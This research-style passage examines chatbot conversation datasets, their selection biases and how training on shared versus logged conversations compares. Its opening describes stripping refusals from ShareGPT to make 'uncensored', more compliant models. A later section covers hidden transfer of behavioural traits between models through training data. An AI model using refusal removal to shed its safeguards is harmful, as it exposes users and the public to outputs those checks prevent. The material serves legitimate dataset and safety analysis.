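Some developers wanted a Vicuna that refused less. LMSYS had said it didn't plan to release its training data, so these developers worked with other copies of ShareGPT. One of these copies, ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered, leaves out many replies with phrases such as "as an AI model". In *sharegpt dataset*, a Hugging Face discussion, the user winglian asked for an official model trained on it. Another user pointed to vicuna-13b-free, which volunteers had already trained on a version of the data.

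The name "unfiltered" is misleading, because this copy of ShareGPT was filtered more heavily. Its makers chose the name because they hoped a model trained on it would have fewer restrictions. In the formula for replies, removing every refusal sets s(x,y) to zero for refusals, regardless of what users chose to share.

The effect of removing refusals depends on what else the collection contains. If ChatGPT refused a kind of request half the time, only examples of compliance remain, and the model learns to comply. If ChatGPT always refused, that kind of request disappears from the data. The model then has no example of either response and has to generalise from other requests. It will probably comply, since the other examples all show compliance.

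Filtering by stock phrases also removes replies that had nothing to do with safety. ChatGPT could use the same opening to say that it had no personal opinions, couldn't open a link or didn't know about recent events. A model trained without such replies may be more likely to respond as if it had read a web page when it hadn't. So a developer should try to remove only refusals and keep the replies in which the chatbot was unable to help.

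Hartford applied the same approach to WizardLM, another open model trained on ChatGPT's answers, and followed its original training procedure as closely as possible. Hartford reports one test prompt, a request for obscene insults, and says the new model is "much more compliant". The post has no refusal rates or accuracy tests, and it doesn't compare the two versions of WizardLM on a set of ordinary requests.

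The effect Hartford describes is plausible, and one prompt may be enough to show that the model changed, but not how much it changed or whether its answers to harmless questions became better or worse. Hartford also removed answers that seemed biased, so the filtered data reflect Hartford's own judgement as well. One commenter asked how anyone could identify such answers without introducing another bias.

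Comparing vicuna-13b-free with the original Vicuna wouldn't settle the question either, because LMSYS and the volunteers used different copies of ShareGPT and cleaned them differently. For a fair test, a developer would train two models from the same copy, one with the refusals removed and the other with the same number of randomly chosen conversations removed, then compare them on risky and ordinary requests.

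### False claims to be ChatGPT

A model trained on ChatGPT's replies may introduce itself as ChatGPT, because ChatGPT does so when asked "Who are you?" LMSYS acknowledged that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately. Dropping conversations that mention OpenAI or ChatGPT removes many of the wrong answers from the training data, but it doesn't teach the model how to identify itself correctly.

Developers therefore add invented conversations that give the chatbot's correct name. FastChat comes with a file of short examples in which users ask in many ways who the chatbot is, and it answers that it is Vicuna, trained by LMSYS. In others, the user asks whether it is based on ChatGPT or GPT-4, and it says no. LLM-ATC's *Finetuning data schema*, the documentation for another training tool, uses a similar conversation to show the required format. FastChat calls its file dummy data for trying out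 the software, so the file alone doesn't prove that LMSYS used these examples to train Vicuna.

The examples work by outnumbering the wrong answers. Suppose a training set still contains 50 conversations in which ChatGPT gives its own name, and the developer adds 950 with the new name. The new name then appears in 95% of the answers to questions about the model's name. This correction has since become routine. A template that mrfakename published on Hugging Face has blanks for the model's name and developer, and includes a denial that the model is ChatGPT.

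Newer models still make this mistake. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models and found that 11 (26.8%) claimed at least once that another organisation had developed them. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. The paper takes this as a sign that text from these companies' models dominates the data other developers use for fine-tuning.

A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have picked up the name from shared conversations, but it could also have done so from ordinary web pages, which have contained many of ChatGPT's answers since 2023. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes how Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, directed a user to an OpenAI web page. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and attributed the similarity to training data that many developers use. The paper also mentions that GPT-4 sometimes called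 itself GPT-3, so a model can misidentify itself even when it learned from its own maker's data.

Sharing probably didn't cause this trait. In one of the earliest WildChat conversations, from April 2023, a user asks GPT-4 what it is, and it names OpenAI as its creator. A developer who trained on WildChat would have had to correct the same mistake. The LMSYS site may have collected even more such exchanges, since people testing an unfamiliar model often start by asking what it is. In both kinds of collection, a developer can find and count these replies before training.

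### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing refusals or false names may not stop a model from picking up traits that aren't visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. A tendency towards harmful behaviour could pass on in the same way. The study appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

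This effect probably doesn't explain what Vicuna took over from ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues found it only when both models were built from the same base model, and Vicuna's base was LLaMA, not an OpenAI model. Vicuna's traits are also visible in ShareGPT's text, so a hidden signal isn't needed to explain them. Nature Asia notes that the study tested simple traits, such as a favourite animal or tree, and that nobody yet knows how more complex ones might be passed on.

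The effect also depends on how developers train the second model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. They found that the transfer was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

The transfer in these experiments also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. In one experiment, a model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, it did so 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but only 12.9% of the time when the researchers left the instructions out. A developer could therefore miss hidden traits by testing a model under different instructions from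 those used in training.

Later studies confirm the effect, but their results differ on how general it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the transfer of animal preferences and found that the effect varied between traits, tasks and models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks it tested, and presents a method to detect and prevent it without harming the model's performance. Those tests largely followed Cloud and colleagues' training set-up, which used LoRA for open models, so they don't settle the objection that the effect depends on LoRA.

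*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures. This would make the effect more relevant to Vicuna. But ordinary sentences can also express a trait openly, so researchers would have to rule out plain imitation before attributing the result to a hidden signal.

The risk is more relevant to developers who fine-tune an open model on conversations with a closely related one. For example, *sharetrawl* includes shared conversations with Qwen, which a developer could use to train an open Qwen model with LoRA. Deleting replies that show an unwanted trait might then not be enough to keep the trained model from picking it up. Users' decisions about what to share wouldn't reliably prevent this either, since users can't see a hidden signal.

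Visible traits can also pass from one model to another through several rounds of training. Almost half of LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of conversations with Vicuna-13B, which learned its style from ShareGPT. A model trained on those replies is trained on logged data, but it still learns indirectly from text that people chose to share in 2022 and 2023. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by training a model only on logged replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The model performed about as well as Vicuna, but they compared only test scores, not how often each model refused, used lists or gave the wrong name.

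## Training the same model on shared and on logged conversations

To find out how sharing affects a trained model, researchers would have to train two copies of the same base model, one on shared conversations and one on logged ones. The base model has to be the same because a better one makes a better chatbot from the same data. The two sets of conversations would need equal amounts of text and replies from the same version of the same chatbot, because the model learns to copy the replies. The researchers would also have to clean and split both sets in the same way, and test both models on requests from neither collection. Several published comparisons meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

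### WildLlama and Vicuna

In the comparison closest in purpose, from 2024, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the WildChat conversations they had gathered by 16 July 2023. They used Vicuna's training code and settings and called the result WildLlama. They then compared it with a Vicuna model of the same size on MT-bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up.

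GPT-4 gave WildLlama an average of 6.35 out of ten and Vicuna 6.13. The gap was wider on follow-up questions (5.90 and 5.57) than on opening questions (6.80 and 6.68). GPT-3.5, which wrote many of WildLlama's training replies, scored 7.94.

GPT-4 also compared the two models' answers directly. WildLlama won 30.94% of these comparisons, tied 49.06% and lost 20.00%, a lead of about 11 percentage points. If all 160 answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on that lead is also about 11 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The margin could be as high as 15 points, because a mistake on one question often carries over to the follow-up.

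WildLlama did best in role-play and coding and was weaker at extraction (finding particular details in a text). The role-play result is consistent with the large number of stories in WildChat. But MT-bench has only ten questions for each skill, so one or two bad answers can noticeably change a skill's score.

It is also unclear which base model Vicuna used in this test. LMSYS built the first Vicuna on the original LLaMA, but FastChat's release notes say that version 1.5 uses Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues write only "Vicuna 7B". Its score of 6.13 lies between the 6.00 that LMSYS's researchers reported for a LLaMA-based Vicuna and the 6.17 they reported for version 1.5. It is closer to the second, but the differences are too small to show which model was tested.

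If Vicuna was trained from LLaMA, the difference in base model alone could explain WildLlama's lead. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA and Llama 2 on the same data and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The Llama 2 version won 57.3% of the time and the LLaMA version 48.6%. If Vicuna was version 1.5, it had the same base model as WildLlama, but their length limits probably differed, because WildLlama's was 2,048 tokens.

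Other differences remain in either case. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, while ShareGPT's came from the ChatGPT website, many of them months earlier. MT-bench is in English, which suits ShareGPT's conversations better than WildChat's. LMSYS removed conversations it considered low-quality, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained on what they call the raw dataset. They identify WildLlama's training data only by its end date, so the two models may also have trained on different amounts of data. The judge, GPT-4, had also written some of WildChat's replies and may have preferred answers in its own style.

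The test shows that a chatbot trained on logged conversations can be about as good as one trained on shared ones, but it can't show whether sharing made Vicuna better or worse.

### Later comparisons with one base model

*Magpie* (2024), a paper about generating training conversations automatically, provides a better-controlled comparison. It gives results for copies of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned with the same settings on different datasets, including 112,000 ShareGPT conversations and 652,000 from WildChat. The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model chooses between the tested model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's for each of 805 requests. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested model if both answers were equally long.

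By this measure, the ShareGPT model won 9.7% of the time and the WildChat model 14.6%. *PIKA* (2025) reports newer scores of 7.0% and 14.8% for the same two datasets. WildChat's lead is well outside the margin of error in both papers, and length can't easily explain it. On tests with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice questions, the two models in *Magpie* scored almost the same, averaging 61.7% and 62.3%.

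This is fairly good evidence that WildChat, used in full, is a better training set than ShareGPT for open-ended requests. But the WildChat model was trained on nearly six times as many conversations, and some of the replies in them came from GPT-4, so its lead may have had nothing to do with whether the conversations were shared or logged.

Zheng and colleagues had much less logged data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HighQuality, a set of 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The model scored 6.03 on MT-bench and 47.7% on the academic test MMLU, compared with 6.17 and 49.8% for Vicuna 1.5. They conclude that the requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M are similar in quality to ShareGPT's.

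Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes. It scored 5.86 on MT-bench and 45.0% on MMLU, and they attribute its lower scores to the open models' weaker answers. They call HighQuality's scores "only slightly worse" than Vicuna's and the second model's "markedly lower", but the gaps are similar. On MT-bench, HighQuality scored 0.14 points below Vicuna, and the second model scored 0.17 points below HighQuality. If the 0.17-point gap is evidence of worse answers, the 0.14-point gap is nearly as strong evidence that HighQuality was trained on worse requests than Vicuna. The researchers also warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from both tests, which could have raised the scores of both models trained on it.

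The table shows the four comparisons.

| Comparison | Shared data | Logged data | Test | Shared score | Logged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ShareGPT, amount not given | WildChat, amount not given | MT-bench | 6.13 | 6.35 |
| Zheng and colleagues | ShareGPT, 370 million tokens | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33 million tokens | MT-bench | 6.17 | 6.03 |
| *Magpie* | ShareGPT, 112,000 conversations | WildChat, 652,000 conversations | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.7% | 14.6% |
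| *PIKA* | ShareGPT, 112,000 conversations | WildChat, 652,000 conversations | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 7.0% | 14.8% |

Wherever the amounts are known, the model trained on more data scored higher, so these scores can't separate the effect of the data's source from the effect of its size. Size may not explain the results, however. In *Magpie*, a model trained on 6.47 million synthetic conversations scored only 9.1%, and LMSYS's researchers had found that 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations worked almost as well on MT-bench as the full set.

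### ShareGPT against other kinds of training data

Two earlier projects compared ShareGPT with datasets that were neither shared nor logged, and their results help explain why ShareGPT became so popular. In one, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of 12 datasets and used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of OpenAI's older Davinci-003. The model trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of the time, more than any other. The model trained on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts won 63.1%, and the one trained on Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote, won 58.1%.

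The judge seems to have favored longer answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. ShareGPT's replies averaged 358 tokens, the most of any dataset. Replies in Baize, a dataset of conversations generated with ChatGPT, averaged only 53 tokens, and the model trained on it had a win rate of 21.9%. ChatGPT wrote the replies in both datasets, so the large gap in win rates probably has more to do with answer length than with people having chosen to share the ShareGPT conversations.

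ShareGPT's lead was smaller on the wider set of tests. The model trained on it averaged 42.0 over six tests, including AlpacaEval, compared with 37.6 for the next best single dataset. A mixture that included ShareGPT averaged 45.2. Training on ShareGPT also lowered the score on questions in 11 languages from 43.2 to 30.5, as expected from a collection almost entirely in English.

One result from Wang and colleagues bears on the idea that people avoid sharing refusals. On a test of hateful text, the model trained on ShareGPT produced toxic answers 2.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on GPT replies had learned to refuse too readily. A shortage of refusals in ShareGPT should have made its model refuse less often. However, the model trained on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts scored 1.2% without any shared conversations, so the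 low rate doesn't depend on sharing.

Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, used human raters to compare two models. They began with about 60,000 ShareGPT conversations and kept about 30,000 after removing duplicates and non-English ones. They trained Koala-Distill on these and on HC3, a set of human and ChatGPT answers, and Koala-All on the same data plus several open datasets. About 100 crowd workers rated Koala-All slightly below Koala-Distill, so the additional data didn't help, though Geng and colleagues note that the difference might not be significant.

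Their results also depended on the choice of test requests. On 180 requests that resembled Alpaca's training data, Koala-All and Alpaca did about equally well. On 180 real requests that people had posted online, raters preferred Koala-All nearly half the time and rated it at least as good as Alpaca in 70% of cases. Geng and colleagues point out that these requests resemble Koala's training data. AlpacaEval takes 156 of its 805 requests from this second set, so it may slightly favour models trained on shared conversations, which makes WildChat's lead in *Magpie* more notable.

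### The coverage test

Zhao and colleagues also compared the collections without judging any answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the first user message of each conversation in one collection, then measured its error in predicting first messages from another. This is the same error that fine-tuning reduces. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

The model trained on WildChat predicted messages in ShareGPT and Open Assistant better than any model except the one trained on the collection being tested. It also came close to the best results on Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of instructions written for training. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that WildChat covers the other collections. They used a version of WildChat that ended in September 2023.

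A low error shows that the training collection contains messages much like those in the test collection, but not that it contains them in the same proportions. Suppose a share *a* of the training messages is distributed exactly like the test collection, and the rest are completely different. For a model that learns its training data perfectly, the additional error per message, compared with training on the test collection itself, is at most

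log(1/a).

If only a tenth of the training messages are of the same kind as the test messages, the additional error is at most log 10, or about 2.3, for a whole message. For ShareGPT's median message of 42 tokens, that is about 0.055 per token, which lowers the probability the model gives each token by only about 5%. A model trained on WildChat could therefore predict ShareGPT's messages well even if the two datasets had very different mixes of topics.

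Real models don't learn perfectly, so a larger training set can also lower the error, and WildChat is much larger than ShareGPT. In the reverse test, a model trained on ShareGPT would probably predict WildChat's Russian messages badly, even if the two collections contained the same kinds of English requests. The test also leaves out the chatbots' replies, so it provides no evidence about which replies people choose to share.

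### What recent training mixtures use

Since 2024, several developers of open models have preferred logged conversations, partly for legal reasons. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of models from Ai2, excluded ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to let anyone train on their conversations or release them. It used 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-4 instead and generally kept the original replies, except for empty ones and those that mentioned a model or its developer.

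They also tested training without WildChat. The smaller model's average score fell from 60.1 to 58.9, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 12.4% to 7.5%. Five training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers averaged between 59.8 and 60.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in average score. But the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. The team didn't replace WildChat with shared conversations, so the test shows the value of real conversations but not whether logged ones are better than shared ones.

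Many later training mixtures keep only the users' requests. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers for WildChat's requests. The larger model's training data included 76,209 of these, or 3.4% of its examples. For the version without reasoning, Ai2 replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies with ones from GPT-4.1. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes the same approach on a larger scale. NVIDIA had a large Qwen3 model answer about 550,000 requests from WildChat, plus others from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

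Some developers still seem to use the original replies. Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) lists WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M among its fine-tuning datasets and doesn't mention replacing the replies. Researchers also still use ShareGPT, which supplies the dialogue in *FastMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the proportions of a training mixture.

Shared requests can also enter a training mixture as part of a dataset with another name. The Tülu 3 team rejected HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, because it contains requests from ShareGPT. NVIDIA used HelpSteer2's requests with new answers for Nemotron Nano 2. A developer who wants to avoid shared conversations therefore has to check where each dataset's requests came from.

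### New replies to old requests

Replacing the replies removes any bias in them from users preferring to share ChatGPT's good answers or its absurd ones. If a new model answers each request once and the developer keeps every answer, the replies reflect how that model ordinarily behaves.

The requests are still those that people chose to share, and that choice may have depended on the old replies. The chance that a request of kind x enters the collection is

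Σ r(y|x)s(x,y),

where, as in the earlier formula for replies, r(y|x) is the chance that the old chatbot gave reply y and s(x,y) the chance that the user then shared the conversation. In an invented example, people make two kinds of request equally often. The old chatbot answers 90% of the first kind well but only 30% of the second. Users share 1% of the good answers and 0.1% of the bad ones. The chance of sharing is then 0.91% for the first kind and 0.37% for the second, so the first makes up 71% of the shared requests instead of 50%. New answers leave that 71% unchanged, and the model gets less practice with the requests that the old chatbot found difficult.

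Longer conversations cause another problem, because users wrote their later messages in response to the old replies. A message such as "No, the second one" may make no sense after a new reply. A developer can keep only the first request and lose the follow-ups, or keep the old replies as context and replace only the last one. With the second method, users' choice of which conversations to share still affects the context.

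Developers usually select among the new replies too. Ai2 discarded answers that named other developers, repeated themselves or broke off during the reasoning. It also removed or reduced excessive greetings and requests that its model couldn't carry out, such as those for images. The resulting data reflects Ai2's choices as well as those of WildChat's users.

*WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) shows how to study replies separately from requests. It collects answers to WildChat's requests from more than 50 open models, so researchers can keep the requests the same and change only which model answers them. Feuer and Hegde's own training mixture outperformed Tülu 3's with 40% as many examples. The reverse experiment would have one model answer equal numbers of requests from ShareGPT and WildChat. Any difference between models trained on the two sets would then come from the requests, but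 it would include the effects of WildChat's unusual website as well as the effect of sharing.

### An experiment that would isolate sharing

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of sharing. To do so, researchers would need shared and unshared conversations that the same people had with the same chatbot during the same period. Donated histories such as InVivoGPT could provide them if the donors included their lists of shared conversations.

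For each shared conversation, the researchers would randomly pick an unshared one by the same user from the same month and with the same model version. They shouldn't match the topics, because a different mix of topics is one of the effects they want to measure. They would then make a second version of both sets, with a single new model answering every request. Finally, they would train a separate copy of one base model on each of the four sets, using equal amounts of text. To avoid the problem with follow-ups, they could use only the first turn of each conversation.

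| Requests | Original replies | New replies from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | A | B |
| Unshared | C | D |

If the letters stand for the trained models' scores on some measure, A − C is the total effect of sharing. B − D is the effect of selecting requests, since the same model wrote both sets of replies. What remains,

(A − C) − (B − D),

estimates the effect of selecting replies. This assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be true. If the original chatbot version were still available, the researchers could ask it the shared requests again and compare its new replies with those that users had shared. This would measure the selection of replies more directly.

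General test scores would not capture many of the relevant differences, so the researchers should also measure how often each model refuses, how long its answers are, and how often it uses lists or is confidently wrong. They should take the test requests from the histories of donors whose conversations they didn't use for training. Each model would need several training runs, because chance differences can be large. Three runs of Tülu 3's larger model, with different random starting numbers, had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. A small base model would make repeated runs practical.

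The number of shared conversations may be the main obstacle. If InVivoGPT's donors had shared 2% of their 138,231 conversations, that would be about 2,800, which may be enough, given how well training on 3,000 ShareGPT conversations worked. If they had shared only 0.2%, that would be about 280, which is too few. Karnam and colleagues would also have to do the training themselves, since they don't release the histories, and their participants may not have agreed to this use. A new donation study could ask for that permission and recruit people who often share their conversations.

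## Choosing, correcting and reporting a collection

Until someone runs such an experiment, researchers have to choose among imperfect collections and correct for what they know about how conversations entered them. A collection that suits one question may be useless for another, so researchers first have to decide what the result should describe.

### Naming the target

The target is the set of conversations that a result is about. It could be everything people do with a chatbot, one group's use of it, or harmful use. If a developer instead wants good example answers for training, the collection doesn't have to represent anyone. The target also needs to specify a product, a period and a unit, as in "all messages from personal ChatGPT accounts in September 2026". A target such as "how people use AI" is too broad to use.

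Choosing the wrong population to weight toward can matter more than any later choice. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) tried several ways of weighting a survey of AI users. The schemes meant to represent all AI users gave nearly the same results as each other and as the unweighted answers. Weighting the same people to resemble the general population changed the results more than any other choice.

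WildChat is a better stand-in for heavy users of Bing Copilot than for typical ones, though it isn't a close match for either. Hicke and Tomlinson measured how much WildChat's mix of subjects differed from that of Copilot users, on a scale where 0 means identical. The score was 0.28 for people who had used Copilot on ten days or fewer and 0.19 for those who had used it on at least 26.

### Matching the source to the purpose

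Shared collections suit studies of long exchanges and recent products. ShareChat keeps citations from Perplexity and Grok and code from Claude, and *sharetrawl* adds new conversations every week. The drawback is that users choose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues had a language model judge whether chatbots did what users wanted. It judged that Claude fully met 88% of requests, ChatGPT 83% and Perplexity 67%. If people prefer to share successes, all three figures are too high for ordinary use. If Perplexity's users share for different reasons than Claude's, the ranking could also be wrong.

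Logs are better for studying ordinary failures and abandoned requests, because they include conversations in which the user gave up. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* uses WildChat for this purpose. WildChat's replies come from old models, but researchers can replace them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then used a judge model to look for 19 kinds of bad behaviour and compared the rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

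In the most direct test so far of a public log against provider records, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. This suggests that WildChat can be used to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to get exact rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of behaviour most relevant to agents, which WildChat hardly covers.

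Researchers looking for examples of harmful use do best to use both kinds of collection, because WildChat has a lot of sexual content and *sharetrawl* has many false claims. Finding rare harms also requires a large collection. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. Researchers who use WildChat to find harmful use need the version that includes flagged conversations.

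Provider statistics are most useful as a benchmark, but a difference between them and a public collection can have several causes. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* found that most Australian conversations in WildChat were work-related, a larger share than in OpenAI's worldwide figures. The difference could come from how Australians use chatbots, from the kind of people who visited WildChat's site, or from the study's broad definition of work, which includes academic activity. Comparing Australians with WildChat's visitors from other countries would keep the site and the definition the same.

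Donated histories are the best source for studying change over time because they record the same people throughout. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, overall use changed about three times as much as individual users did, mainly because newcomers had different habits. A researcher who cannot track users could easily mistake the arrival of newcomers for a change in existing users' behaviour. WildChat's trends can also be in the wrong direction. Information gathering, meaning research beyond simple factual questions, rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of tasks in Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat.

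Karnam and colleagues used InVivoGPT, their collection of donated chat histories, to study how often people follow ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing a conversation. The share of conversations in which the user did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%. However, all the donors still had accounts when the study began in 2025, so the data for the early months leave out people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave it up.

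Representativeness matters least when a collection is used to train a model. A developer can generate new replies to the requests, so the choice of collection depends mainly on whether the requests cover the tasks the model should learn and whether users agreed to their use in training.

### Reweighting by topic

If a collection has the wrong mix of topics, a researcher can count some conversations more than others. The weight of each conversation is

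target share of its topic / share of its topic in the collection.

Statisticians call this post-stratification. The target shares could come from OpenAI Signals if the collection uses the same topics and also counts messages.

In an invented example, a collection of 10,000 conversations covers two topics.

| Topic | Share of collection | Refusal rate | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
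| A | 40% | 1% | 20% | 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 3% | 80% | 1.33 |

The raw refusal rate is

0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 3% = 2.2%.

With the target shares, it becomes

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 3% = 2.6%.

Counting refusals gives the same result. The 40 refusals in topic A count as 20 and the 180 in topic B count as 240, for a total of 260 in 10,000.

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because some conversations count for more than others. The formula for the effective number of users also works here, with weights in place of conversations per user. The 10,000 weighted conversations give an estimate about as precise as 8,570 unweighted ones would, which is a small loss. The loss would be much larger if the target gave 80% to a topic that made up only 2% of the collection.

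Researchers often want to correct for language, month and platform as well as topic. Dividing a collection by all four at once leaves many groups with few or no conversations. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, covers two alternatives. Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of totals at a time, such as topics and then languages, and repeats this until the weights match every set. Inverse propensity weighting uses a model to estimate each person's chance of being in the sample, and gives more weight to people with a low chance. The results can depend heavily on the model, and including many variables can make the weights erratic.

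Estimating these chances requires individual records from both inside and outside the sample. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) had such records in the site's logs and used them to compare readers who answered its survey with a control group. It trained a model to predict who would answer and gave more weight to respondents who resembled non-respondents. A chatbot company could do the same with shared and unshared conversations. Outsiders have only the company's published totals, so they can use only post-stratification or raking.

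No published study appears to correct a public chatbot collection in any of these ways and then check the result against provider records.

### What reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting can't add conversations that the collection lacks. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) states the formal requirement that everyone in the target population must have had some chance of entering the sample. Suppose the target in the example is 20% topic A, 70% topic B and 10% topic C, which the collection doesn't contain. Topics A and B contribute 2.3 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Topic C could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so based on the data alone, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 12.3%.

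A collection can also cover a topic but lack some kinds of use within it. WildChat contains many coding requests but hardly any sessions in which an agent edits files and runs tests for an hour. Giving its coding conversations more weight would bring Technical Help to its target share but would not add any of these sessions.

Selection within a topic is harder to detect. The weights assume that the conversations in each topic are typical of that topic. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) gives the general condition that the variables used for weighting must account for how people entered the sample. Topic alone doesn't meet this condition if users also consider the reply when deciding whether to share.

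Suppose that in topic B, users share refused conversations half as often as others. The collection has 3 refusals for every 97 other conversations in that topic. Before sharing, there must have been 6 for every 97, so the true refusal rate is 6/103, or about 5.8%. If topic A has no such problem, the true overall rate is

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 5.8% ≈ 4.9%.

Reweighting to correct the mix of topics raised the estimate from 2.2% to 2.6%, which removed only about 15% of the error. The corrected estimate is still little more than half the true rate.

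Reweighting can make an estimate worse. If users found topic B's refusals funny and shared them twice as often as other conversations, the true rate in topic B would be about 1.5% and the overall rate 1.4%. The raw 2.2% would then be closer to the truth than the corrected 2.6%. Since nobody has measured how refusals affect sharing, a careful report would give the corrected figure, the range from 1.4% to 4.9%, and the assumptions behind that range.

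Corrections made in practice have left similar errors. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Using only problems that the model had solved correctly raised the measured rate from 51% to about 58%. Reweighting by the number of steps in each problem removed 23% or 34% of that increase, depending on the method.

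A larger sample doesn't correct bias. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official vaccination records. The US Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 people per round, weighted its answers by age, sex, race, education and state, but by May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 14 percentage points. A Facebook survey with 250,000 answers a week was wrong by 17 points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4. The Facebook survey's error had been a few points in January, so the survey overestimated the rise in vaccination as well as its level.

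Statisticians can express this kind of bias as a loss of sample size. If a sample contains a fraction f of the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the trait of interest, the sample is worth at most about

f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

randomly chosen people. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) applies this to polls before the 2016 US presidential election. Answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, were worth about 400 random ones. By the formula, a correlation of only 0.005 is enough to cause this loss.

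The formula also suggests measuring the bias once and subtracting it from later estimates. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a 60,000-person survey from 2024 whose organisers had matched respondents to US adults. The survey still underestimated Donald Trump's vote, with a typical error of 13 percentage points per state. Correcting it with the bias known from 2016 reduced the error to 5 points. Chooi notes that the correction probably worked because the bias was similar in both years.

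Researchers could use donated chatbot histories to estimate how much less often people share refusals than other responses, then use that ratio to correct ShareChat's refusal rate. The correction would be most convincing if the histories and ShareChat covered the same product and period, since people's reasons for sharing may change.

### Repeating the analysis on both kinds of collection

A simpler safeguard is to run the same analysis on both a shared collection and a logged one. A result that holds in both is less likely to come from self-selection or from WildChat's unusual visitors.

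Biswas and Lin found a result that doesn't carry over. They examined replies that came with a reasoning trace (text in which the model works through the problem before answering) and compared how often users checked the answer with how often they disputed it. The table shows relative risk ratios, where 1 means the trace made no difference.

| Change associated with a reasoning trace | ShareChat | WildChat |
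|---|---|---|
| Checking rather than accepting | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| Disputing rather than accepting | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| Checking rather than disputing (95% interval) | 0.88 (0.82–0.94) | 1.16 (1.05–1.28) |

A designer might conclude from ShareChat alone that showing a model's reasoning provokes arguments, and from WildChat alone that it prevents them. Combining the collections hides this conflict, because the pooled ratio of checking to disputing is 0.94 (interval 0.70 to 1.27), which looks like no effect.

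Biswas and Lin warn that separate results for each collection don't test whether the collections differ. But the published intervals allow a rough test. WildChat's ratio is about 1.3 times ShareChat's (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 1.5), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

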